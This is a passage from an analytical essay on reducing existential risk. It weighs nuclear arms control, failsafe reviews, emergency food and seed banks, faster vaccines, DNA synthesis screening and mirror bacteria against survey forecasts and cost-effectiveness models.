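out of a total of 5. At the same rate, it would reach about 0.7 points by 2045, or 14% of the total. Reviews would not prevent every mistake, yet the median expert expected them to cut the total by 20%. For superforecasters, the same calculation attributes only about 1% of the risk to mistaken launches, and they expected a cut of 10%.

The expected cuts in risk seem high, even though medians are poorly suited to such calculations and some participants thought that reviews would also prevent some deliberate attacks by improving decisions in a crisis. The median participant thought that an accidental explosion, one that no leader had ordered, would not change the risk of catastrophe. About 15% thought it would lower the risk by shocking governments into action. On that view, preventing the accident would also prevent the shock, but no participant concluded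 that failsafe reviews would do harm.

### What $500 million might buy

Participants also estimated the chance that governments would adopt each policy, both without extra funding and if a non-profit team had $500 million to spend on getting it adopted. For the communications network, the experts' median rose from 15% to 25% with the money, and the superforecasters' from 10% to 18%. The experts' median estimate of the network's effect was a fall of 0.85 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was 0.1 points. Multiplying the increase in the chance of adoption by the effect gives

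- experts: (25% − 15%) × 0.85 = 0.085 percentage points
- superforecasters: (18% − 10%) × 0.1 = 0.008 percentage points

The tenfold gap comes almost entirely from disagreement about how much risk there is for the network to remove.

These products are only illustrative, because the person with the median answer to one question usually doesn't have the median answer to the next. For example, a 25% cut in a 5% risk would be 1.25 points, but the experts' median estimate of the reduction was 0.85 points. Similarly, raising the chance of adoption from 15% to 25% multiplies it by about 1.7, but the median expert thought the money would multiply it by 1.4. Using 1.4 instead lowers the experts' result from 0.085 points to about 0.05.

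The timing assumptions also make the network look more effective. Participants judged its effect as if work would start immediately, but gave governments three more years when judging the chance of adoption. A network that arrived later would have less time to prevent a war before 2045. Williams and colleagues advise against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, since much of the value of these policies may lie in preventing wars that would kill far more than their threshold of 10 million people.

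### The case for smaller arsenals

The United States and Russia have cut their arsenals from over 60,000 warheads combined in the mid-1980s to roughly 4,000 each now, by the estimates in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, this helped lead to a 1987 treaty that eliminated a category of missiles and a 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons. There was no nuclear war during the build-up, and there has been none since the cuts began, so we cannot tell from this record whether the cuts lowered the risk.

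The main link between the size of arsenals and existential risk is nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years because there is no rain at that height to wash it out. With fewer weapons, governments could start fewer fires. Researchers often simulate a war between India and Pakistan that puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and one between the United States and Russia that puts 150 million tonnes there.

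Modest cuts might make little difference. Even if the amount of soot fell in proportion to the number of warheads, halving both arsenals would leave 75 million tonnes, 15 times as much as in the regional war. To get down to the regional war's 5 million tonnes, each country would have to cut its arsenal from 4,000 warheads to about 130. Soot might also fall by a smaller proportion than warheads. A government with thousands of warheads can aim many of them at enemy missiles in remote areas, but one with a hundred has little hope of destroying the other side's forces and more reason to threaten its cities, where there is more to burn.

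### Deterrence and the incentive to strike first

Rethink Priorities warns that limiting the damage of a nuclear war could weaken deterrence and so make war more likely. The existential risk from nuclear war is the chance of war multiplied by the chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe. If cutting arsenals halved the chance that a war leads to catastrophe, it would lower the risk unless it at least doubled the chance of war. The review suggests that complete disarmament might lead to more conventional wars, and that governments might develop other dangerous technologies to replace nuclear weapons.

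Smaller arsenals might also give a leader more reason to attack first in a crisis, depending on which weapons remain. If each side has 400 missiles with one warhead each, and destroying a missile in its silo takes two warheads, an attacker who fires everything destroys only 200 missiles and has none left against the other side's 200. If each side instead has 100 missiles with four warheads each, an attacker can fire 50 missiles, send two warheads at each of the enemy's 100, and keep 50 in reserve. Each side has 400 warheads in both cases, but striking first gives an advantage only when several warheads share a missile, and each side knows that the other can make the same calculation.

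A treaty makes a first strike less attractive if it removes missiles with several warheads or leaves more of the remaining weapons on submarines, which are hard to find. A treaty that keeps only the multi-warhead missiles could make a first strike more attractive, even while reducing the total number of weapons. Rethink Priorities rates fewer warheads per missile as a "major" reduction in risk, and partial disarmament as "moderate" and harder to achieve.

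Very small arsenals could also make a surprise attack more tempting. If an attack destroyed 90% of a country's warheads, a country that started with 1,500 would have 150 left, but one that started with 100 would have only 10, perhaps few enough for the attacker to trust its missile defences to stop them. Cheating also matters more, because 50 hidden warheads would give a much larger advantage over a rival with 100 than over one with 1,500.

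It is uncertain how strongly such calculations would influence leaders. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) describes three workshops in which 36 experts worked through imagined crises involving the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Participants thought an adversary might put its nuclear forces on alert because it feared losing them, but disagreed about how much that fear would contribute to a decision to use them first.

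In the 2024 survey, 25 experts considered a new US–Russian treaty to succeed New START, which had capped both countries' deployed long-range weapons. The median expert expected it to cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, the same as failsafe reviews. Williams and colleagues urge caution because the group was so small. Joint, verified cuts would probably lower the risk, but smaller stockpiles are not obviously safer, because the advantage of striking first depends on which weapons remain. A treaty would more clearly reduce the risk if it removed the weapons most useful for striking first and left each side able to retaliate.

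### Arms control after New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On-site inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two largest arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years.

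Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate", according to Fox News. China refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller. It has over 600 warheads and may have about 1,000 by 2030. The American position has some basis in deterrence, because if the United States and Russia each cut to 1,000 warheads, the United States could face two rivals with arsenals as large as its own. But while Washington waits for China, Russia's arsenal is also without limits.

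In late September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, repeated the 1985 declaration and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no talks on reducing arsenals (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, welcomed the statement but wanted action on disarmament. The survey's median participant thought that summits between adversaries would leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged, which gives little reason to expect much from the meeting alone.

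### From 10 million deaths to an existential catastrophe

A war that killed 10 million people would be a global catastrophe, but more than 99% of humanity would survive it. Estimating how much hotlines or treaties lower existential risk also requires the probability that such a war would lead to extinction or permanent collapse, which Williams and colleagues did not ask about.

Forecasts of larger wars don't supply the missing number. In a 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters gave a median chance of 1.8% that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least a tenth by 2050. In 2024, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people by 2045. The groups and dates differed, but dividing one figure by the other would imply that the larger disaster is more likely than the smaller one, even though any war that killed a tenth of humanity would also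 kill 10 million people.

The other approach is to work out the physical effects of a large war. The US Congress ordered such a study in 2021, and the National Academies published it as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It starts with four plausible scenarios for the use of nuclear weapons and follows the effects through fires, smoke, climate and ecosystems to human society, leaving out radioactive fallout. It finds the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in the effects on ecosystems and society, where human decisions matter. It also notes that uncertainty accumulates from each step to the next.

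A simple formula shows how quickly it can accumulate in the first few steps. The amount of soot in the upper atmosphere is

area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that rises high enough

If each factor could easily be half or twice its best estimate, and the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by about a factor of four in either direction. With an estimate of 150 million tonnes, the true amount could be anywhere from under 40 million to 600 million. This range doesn't include uncertainty about crops or politics.

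*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists' disagreement about how severe a nuclear winter would be. The National Academies recommended that US agencies support systematic comparisons between models. The message at the study's launch was that research should focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. For existential risk, though, the extreme cases matter most, even if they are unlikely.

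*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses earlier simulations of the 5-million-tonne and 150-million-tonne wars to estimate extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Soot heats the upper atmosphere and destroys ozone, which normally blocks ultraviolet light. The paper estimates that even the war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths in those three countries. Those deaths would be terrible, but they would not bring humanity closer to extinction. The simulations also begin with the soot already in the air, so they cannot show whether real fires would put that much there.

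Rethink Priorities considers it unlikely that even a nuclear war followed by billions of deaths from famine would cause an existential catastrophe, but thinks the odds are still uncomfortably high. If q is the chance that a nuclear catastrophe becomes an existential one, spending $500 million on a communications network would lower existential risk by 0.085 × q percentage points on the experts' figures. Ord estimates the existential risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in a million over a century, or 0.0001 percentage points. The network would reduce existential risk by as much as eliminating the asteroid and comet risk if q were about 0.12% on the experts' figures, or about 1.25% on the superforecasters' figures.

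The first threshold is low for a category that includes an all-out war between the United States and Russia, but the second is more doubtful. Both rest on the untested assumption that the network would prevent the largest wars as effectively as smaller ones. The value of q also depends on how many survivors could find enough to eat, because famine could kill far more people than the explosions.

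## Seed banks and emergency food

Soot from burning cities, gases from a supervolcano or dust from a large impact could block enough sunlight to ruin most harvests for years. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) regard a full-scale war between the United States and Russia as the most likely cause and expect its smoke to block sunlight for 5 to 10 years. The world has about six months of food stored.

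They cite an estimate that, with those stocks, five years without sunlight would kill about 90% of the people who had survived the war itself. Half a year's food spread over five years would feed one person in ten, which gives the same figure. The estimate assumes that countries keep trading but nobody sends aid, migrates or fights over food. Some crops would probably still grow. Researchers at Penn State University simulated corn harvests under different amounts of soot, and PreventionWeb reports that in their simulations world production fell by 7% after a regional war and 80% after a global one.

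The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit, researches and promotes what it calls resilient foods, which people could produce with little sunlight. Ben West named ALLFED alongside seed banks in answer to Rose's question.

### What seed banks can do

The best-known seed bank, the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, lies more than 100 metres inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island and stores seeds at −18°C. Seed collections around the world send it duplicates, which they still own. A delivery in February 2026 brought the total to over 1.38 million samples, according to News Ghana's *Arctic Seed Vault Hits 1.3 Million Samples in Historic 2026 Deposit* (2026). Norway's foreign minister has said that countries can collect their seeds after a disaster and start again, according to Polsat News' *Jedno z najważniejszych miejsc na świecie. "Arka Noego" znów się otwiera* (2026).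 The vault also matters for smaller disasters, such as wars. Ukraine recently sent 773 samples, its first delivery since the full-scale Russian invasion, and has now backed up about 10% of its national collection, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault*.

The vault cannot feed people while they wait for sunlight to return. According to Lebanon24's *داخل قبو يوم القيامة في القطب الشمالي.. تحديث مستمر وتحذير*, it would hold 2.5 billion seeds of 4.5 million varieties when full. That is less than one seed for each person alive. If every seed were a grain of wheat weighing 0.04 grams, they would weigh 100 tonnes in total, enough to feed about 450 people for a year.

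Restarting farms from the vault would also take time. A sample of 500 wheat grains weighs about 20 grams. If farmers harvest 50 grains for each one they sow, they need three harvests to produce 2.5 tonnes, enough to plant roughly 17 hectares. Seed banks therefore help people who have already survived by other means, mainly by restoring varieties that farmers have lost or eaten. The Penn State team proposed "agricultural resilience kits" of fast-growing, cold-tolerant seed, ready to plant during the disaster itself.

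### Food with little or no sunlight

García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues (2022) write in *Methane Single Cell Protein* that storing enough food for a disaster lasting 5 to 10 years would be excessively expensive. Denkenberger and colleagues add that filling the stores quickly would leave millions more people malnourished now. Existing stocks are still essential, because every other response takes months to start.

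Farmers could move hardy crops to places that stay warm enough. Until this year, the case for this rested on computer models that nobody had checked against plants grown in such conditions. Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, grew wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers that imitated an extreme nuclear winter. In the tropical chamber, at 18 to 20°C and with about a tenth of full midday sunlight, all three gave viable yields. In the temperate chamber, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, which the crop models had not predicted. The work is a preprint, and Denkenberger is a co-author. Growth chambers keep out pests and drought, so yields in a field would probably be lower. The choice of crop also depends on the place. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, left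 out potatoes because frost damages their leaves.

Seaweed grows in dim light, and people in many countries already eat it. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* suggests that substantial extra production could begin six months after the disaster, about when stocks would run out. But production would start from a small base, since the 2012 harvest of 3 million dry tonnes would give 8 billion people about a gram each per day.

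Single-cell protein comes from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Companies already make it, mostly for animal feed, but it would need about a year to contribute much. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture (2025)* considers a harsher case, in which nothing new grows outdoors, and finds that the United States could probably feed itself on industrial food if it had some warning. Current products don't provide complete nutrition, so people would need other foods or supplements.

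Factories can also turn plant fibre into sugar, and a few companies do. The emergency plan is to convert paper mills, which already handle large amounts of wood. In a 2023 funding appeal, ALLFED proposed converting a university pilot plant, far smaller than a commercial mill, at a cost of about $2.2 million over four years.

All the industrial options need electricity, machinery and transport. Denkenberger and colleagues expect most infrastructure to survive outside the areas under attack, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down power, water and trade far from any explosion. Tropical crops need less machinery than a protein factory, but they still need seed, fertiliser and transport for the harvest.

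### What the cost-effectiveness models assume

Denkenberger and colleagues used a model to estimate how much preparation would be worth to humanity's long-term future. Three of the four authors are associated with ALLFED, which would benefit if donors accepted the paper's conclusions. The model has two versions. Denkenberger chose the inputs for one, partly from a survey of researchers, and Anders Sandberg chose them for the other. The table shows the main inputs for a full-scale war, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

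| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning and research | $26–190 million | $10–100 million |
| Years for which it stays useful | 5–50 | 30–150 |
| Chance of war per year | 0.006–2% | 0.02–1.5% |
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential if war happens | 1–90% | 5–10% |
| Share of that loss which preparation prevents | 3–90% | 10–50% |
| Share of the benefit lost because preparation encourages war | 1–10% | 0.1–1% |

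A computer draws a random value for each input, works out the benefit per dollar and repeats this up to 32,000 times. Leaving smaller food shortages aside, the calculation is roughly

benefit = chance of war per year × years × loss × share prevented

With average inputs, the survey version gives about 1.5% of humanity's long-term potential (0.6% × 20 × 42% × 30%), and Sandberg's gives about 0.5% (0.5% × 75 × 7% × 20%). The survey version's range of benefit per dollar spans a factor of 1,000. Sandberg's spans only a factor of 30, but this reflects one person's confidence rather than better data.

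The annual chance of war is the best-supported input, since it draws on an analysis of false alarms and on the decades without a nuclear war, but it still looks high. At 0.5% a year, the chance of a full-scale war by 2045 would be about 10%. That is twice the median expert estimate of 5% in the 2024 survey, even though the survey also counted smaller wars.

The figures for how much long-term potential a disaster would destroy, and how much of that loss preparation would prevent, are guesses. Eight of the 32 researchers invited to the survey replied. Two of them had co-written the paper, and four had links to ALLFED. The survey version and Sandberg's version differ most on smaller disasters that cut the world's food by a tenth. The average loss of long-term potential from these was 13% in the survey version and 0.03% in Sandberg's.

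### The comparison with AI safety

The paper compares emergency food with research on keeping advanced AI under control, because many existential risk researchers give that research the highest priority. Its model of AI safety work assumes that there will be about 500 safety researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling all their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. With these inputs, in the survey version, the last dollar of a $100 million food programme does about six times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety. The probability that food is the better use of money is 84% in that version and 93% in Sandberg's.

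These percentages cover only the uncertainty that the authors put into the model. Nobody has measured the 3%, for example, and someone who thought the right figure was 18% would find the two causes about equal. *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), by the same team, models disasters that disable electricity and industry. It gives a 50% to 88% probability that preparing for them is more cost-effective than AI safety.

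The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, asked three outsiders to assess *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. Bates, Hanea and Janzwood gave it 40, 80 and 65 out of 100, respectively. Janzwood disclosed a friendship with Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper. Alex Bates, a specialist in cost-effectiveness, was the most critical and thought it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could remove some 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. To Bates, the estimate seemed to leave out raw materials and assume that supply chains would survive. The authors replied that it covered only preparation before the disaster, but agreed that it was probably too low.

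Bates also objected that the paper never compares emergency food with doing nothing. It assumes that both causes help and compares only how much each helps, so it could rank food first even if food preparation did harm. The model therefore cannot be used to answer Rose's question.

Rethink Priorities' own rough estimate for a project to demonstrate rapid food production is about $260 million per 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk, with a 70% range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. Denkenberger and colleagues' reply to their reviewers implies about $2 million, just below the low end of that range.

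### Whether preparation could make war more likely

Max Daniel gave two reasons why West's answer was not obvious. If leaders know that alternative foods exist, nuclear war may seem less disastrous to them and so become more likely. Emergency food could also create a false sense of security and draw effort away from more effective measures.

As with smaller arsenals, a large enough rise in the chance of war would cancel the gain. If preparation cuts q, the chance that a war becomes existential, by a share m and raises the chance of war by a share x, the risk stays the same when

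(1 + x)(1 − m) = 1, so x = m / (1 − m)

| Cut in the chance that war becomes existential | Increase in the chance of war that cancels it | A 5% chance of war would have to reach |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.1% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 11% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 30% | 43% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 10% |

The better the preparation, the more the likelihood of war could rise before it cancelled the gain in existential safety, though poor preparation leaves room for almost no rise. However, even a rise far too small to cancel the gain could lead to extra wars that kill many millions of people.

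The history of nuclear arsenals gives some idea of how strongly leaders react to the expected death toll of a war. According to Denkenberger and colleagues, Mikhail Gorbachev named studies of nuclear winter as one reason for cutting the Soviet stockpile. They estimate that arsenals shrank by about 20% during the Cold War, which lowered the potential damage by perhaps 10%, while the expected death toll rose about tenfold. They divide the 10% fall in damage by the tenfold rise in expected deaths and conclude that renewed complacency would cancel only about 1% of the benefit of preparation.

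Under a harsher assumption, emergency food would completely remove the fear of nuclear winter and arsenals would grow back. Potential damage would then rise by about 11%, and preparation would still lower existential risk if it cut q by more than 10%. The average cuts in both models exceed that threshold, but the low end of the survey version's range is only 3%. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single episode, when the Soviet Union was also running out of money, and concerns the size of arsenals, not the decision to use them.

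Denkenberger and colleagues think that a leader in a crisis would hardly consider famine in countries outside the war. But nuclear winter would also starve the attacker's own people, which gives a leader a reason for restraint that emergency food would weaken. People had the same worry about civil defence when the superpowers built shelters. No nuclear war followed, so we can't tell from that history whether shelters made leaders bolder. Retaliation would destroy the attacker's cities whether or not the survivors had emergency food, so food plans probably change a leader's decision to attack very little.

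Daniel's second objection makes the first one worse. Leaders respond to the protection they believe they have, whether or not it would keep survivors alive. An untested plan that governments advertise widely could therefore create a large false sense of security while cutting q only slightly. Tests such as the growth chambers reduce this danger by exposing failures before anyone relies on the plan. Diversion of money is a smaller concern for now. By 2022 donors had spent under $1 million directly on resilient foods, while a single American agency was spending about $2 billion a year on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

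West is probably right about the direction of the effect, most clearly for seed banks, since it is hard to imagine an Arctic seed vault making a leader more willing to risk war. For emergency food, the claim holds if the preparations would work.

### If starvation rarely ends in extinction

Even a severe nuclear winter might leave some countries able to feed themselves. A study of 38 island countries, reported in Sözcü's *Küresel bir çöküşten kurtulma şansı en yüksek olan 7 ülke*, found that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands could each produce over 2,200 kilocalories per person per day after a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the air. Australia could produce about 16,000. Australia and New Zealand import fuel, fertiliser and farm machinery, so their harvests could fall once trade stopped, but that alone would be far from enough to cause human extinction.

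Permanent collapse is harder to rule out. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that survivors might fail to rebuild because earlier generations had used up the most accessible fuels and minerals, or because the climate was less stable than in the past 10,000 years. The trauma might also lead to a lasting worldwide tyranny. Nobody has good evidence of how likely any of this is, so estimates of q differ greatly.

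Suppose the chance of war by 2045 is 5% and preparation cuts q, the chance that a war becomes existential, by a fifth. If q is 42%, the survey's average, preparation lowers existential risk by 0.42 percentage points. The reduction is 0.07 points with Sandberg's 7%, and 0.001 points if only one war in a thousand would become existential. If the chance of war is 1%, as the superforecasters estimated, the last figure falls to 0.0002 points, about twice Ord's figure for asteroids and comets.

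## Faster vaccines, screened DNA orders and a ban on mirror bacteria

Emergency food would help people after a catastrophe had ruined their harvests. Some measures against an engineered pandemic, one caused by a pathogen that people had altered or built, could work earlier. Governments can speed up vaccine development and require companies that make DNA to check what they are selling and to whom. Scientists can agree never to build mirror bacteria.

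These measures depend on cooperation to different degrees. A single country can develop vaccines faster and share them. Screening DNA orders works well only if nearly every supplier does it. A ban on mirror bacteria, which could spread across the world, fails if even one group breaks it. Even so, the proposed ban has won unusually wide support among scientists since 2024.

### From a genetic sequence to a dose

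Khorton answered Rose by suggesting research into developing vaccines much faster. The idea came from an interview with Tom Kalil, a former White House science official who had found money for such work. Kalil thought it might help against Ebola and, if it succeeded, would almost certainly improve the response to later diseases, perhaps including engineered ones.

Manufacturers of older vaccines usually grow a virus, or parts of it, in eggs or cells, and need a different process for each new vaccine. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that make the body's cells produce one protein from the pathogen, and the immune system learns to recognise that protein. For a new disease, scientists change the instructions and keep most of the manufacturing process. They can design a candidate within days of reading the pathogen's genome. Animal tests, human trials, mass production and delivery take up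 the rest of the time before people can be vaccinated.

Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 around 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received an experimental mRNA vaccine on 16 March, about 65 days later, and Britain authorised an mRNA vaccine for public use on 2 December, after about 326 days. The previous record, for mumps in the 1960s, was about four years. Four-fifths of the 326 days came after the first injection, so faster design alone would now save little. Companies saved more time by overlapping trial stages and building up production before the results were in, while governments carried much of the financial risk. Earlier research on related coronaviruses had also shown which protein to target. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccines, wants to cut the time from genome to authorisation to 100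 days.

Speed matters because outbreaks grow exponentially at first. If infections double every ten days, a vaccine that is ready thirty days sooner arrives when the outbreak is one-eighth as large. But a pathogen that could cross the world within weeks would spread widely before even a 100-day vaccine was ready, unless masks, travel limits or cleaner indoor air slowed it down. Vaccine development also needs money between pandemics, when funding is easy to cut. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

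Max Daniel argued that faster vaccines might not obviously lower the risk, because some of the research might be open to misuse and leaders who trusted rapid vaccines might neglect other defences against biological threats.

Experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, so that scientists can prepare for it, could help an attacker a great deal, while a quicker way to run trials or fill vials would help little. In July 2026 the US government stopped funding the most dangerous of these experiments under the *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The policy acknowledges that some research contributes to medical countermeasures and asks officials to weigh this against possible harm to society. Infectious disease experts objected that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks,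 as Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports. Both sides have a case when the experiment itself creates the danger, but most of what shortened the path to a COVID-19 vaccine involved no such experiment.

As with emergency food, false confidence would have to be severe to cancel out the benefit of a programme that works well. This concern is stronger if leaders count on a 100-day vaccine before anyone has produced one. Faster vaccines probably reduce existential risk, but how much depends on how fast the worst pathogens would spread.

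### How a supplier checks an order

Instead of making genes themselves, biologists often send a sequence to a company, which assembles the DNA or RNA and posts it to them. This has sped up medical research, but someone could also order a dangerous pathogen's genetic material, by accident or on purpose.

Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes a check with two parts. The supplier first compares the order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, which the industry calls a "sequence of concern", it looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Official US guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* summarises, also asks everyone involved to keep records when such sequences change hands. Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in a customer's own laboratory,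 need a check before they print because no supplier sees the order.

Many suppliers already screen orders under a common protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. Gammack, whose company sells DNA, calls this "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, and a competitor that skips it may win the sale. Gammack's company would gain if the law imposed the same costs on its competitors, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Gammack also wants better screening technology, because artificial intelligence is changing how people design biological sequences and current checks rely mostly on databases of known threats.

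### Who has to check

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy, which comes fully into force in October 2027. Two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative describe it in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must

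- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

Benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. NIST will also run tests designed to expose suppliers' failures, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault.

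The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells to both covered and uncovered customers may choose to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's role depends on funding from Congress.

Only legislation can close this gap, and it has support from people who seldom agree. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Five Republicans and five Democrats had signed a letter to the White House calling for mandatory standards, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation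 (2026). In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates, security experts and DNA manufacturers in an open letter supporting mandatory screening, described in Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NTI hopes the next Congress will merge the Senate bill with a similar one in the House.

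The European Commission has also included screening in proposed biotechnology legislation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares American policy with initiatives in the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. Hopkins expects American rules to spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers will have to follow them. Hopkins also warns of deadlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulators.

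Screening is still well short of full coverage worldwide. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on biological security. The foundation wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and ordinary researchers to still get their DNA cheaply and easily.

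The foundation also aims for "strategic ambiguity", meaning that governments and companies should avoid revealing which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. If 80% of suppliers screen orders and 90% of those recognise a dangerous sequence, a person who chose a supplier at random would face a 72% chance of refusal, and would quite possibly be reported to the authorities. Someone who knew which suppliers did not screen could order from one of them, and the other 80% would offer no protection. Screening could still stop careless or poorly informed people, who may be the majority of those who would try.

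There is little reason to doubt that screening DNA orders lowers existential risk, but it is much less clear by how much. Screening could slow vital research or give governments a reason to relax other controls, but it delays few orders, and the false security would be no greater than with other partial protections.

### What experts expect from screening

For a summer 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then repeated the estimate under various assumptions about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and about measures to prevent misuse. The forecasters were not asked for ten-year estimates, so the last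 column of the table calculates them from the annual figures, assuming the annual chance stays the same.

| Assumption | Median expert estimate for 2028 | Same rate over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% | 4% |

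On these figures, the measures would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds. The relative risk is 0.32, which is a larger proportional cut than the median nuclear expert expected from all six policies in the 2024 survey combined.

These measures go well beyond current American policy. Experts were asked to assume that major economies required screening by law, that companies protected their models against prompts designed to bypass their safeguards, and that the most advanced models stayed proprietary. But the American screening rule covers only federally funded buyers, and some developers publish powerful models for anyone to download and modify. The combined figure also doesn't separate the reduction due to screening from the rest.

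The baseline was soon out of date. Most participants expected AI to match top virologists on a written test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model already did so when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested it in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then imply a risk of 1.5%, five times the baseline. That reading may be too strong, because people who imagine AI passing one test early may also imagine faster progress on everything else, which would account for some of the increase. Success on a written test may also be a poor guide to work at the bench, which a 2026 laboratory trial with novices examined directly. Oddly, the median risk estimate was lower for AI that helped half of all non-experts to make a virus than for AI that did well on a test.

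The study concerns epidemics far smaller than an existential catastrophe. COVID-19 killed many times more than 100,000 people without bringing humanity close to extinction. Measures that stop a novice from causing a moderate epidemic might do little against a well-funded group with its own experts and equipment, which is more likely to be capable of something worse. The experts' figures are therefore good evidence that screening and safeguards would save lives, but only weakly indicate how much they would reduce existential risk.

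### What mirror bacteria are

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. The two forms have the same atoms in the same order but do not fit the same partner molecules. Life on Earth almost always uses only one form. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA is right-handed. People can taste left-handed glucose but cannot digest it (The Straits Times, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, 2026).

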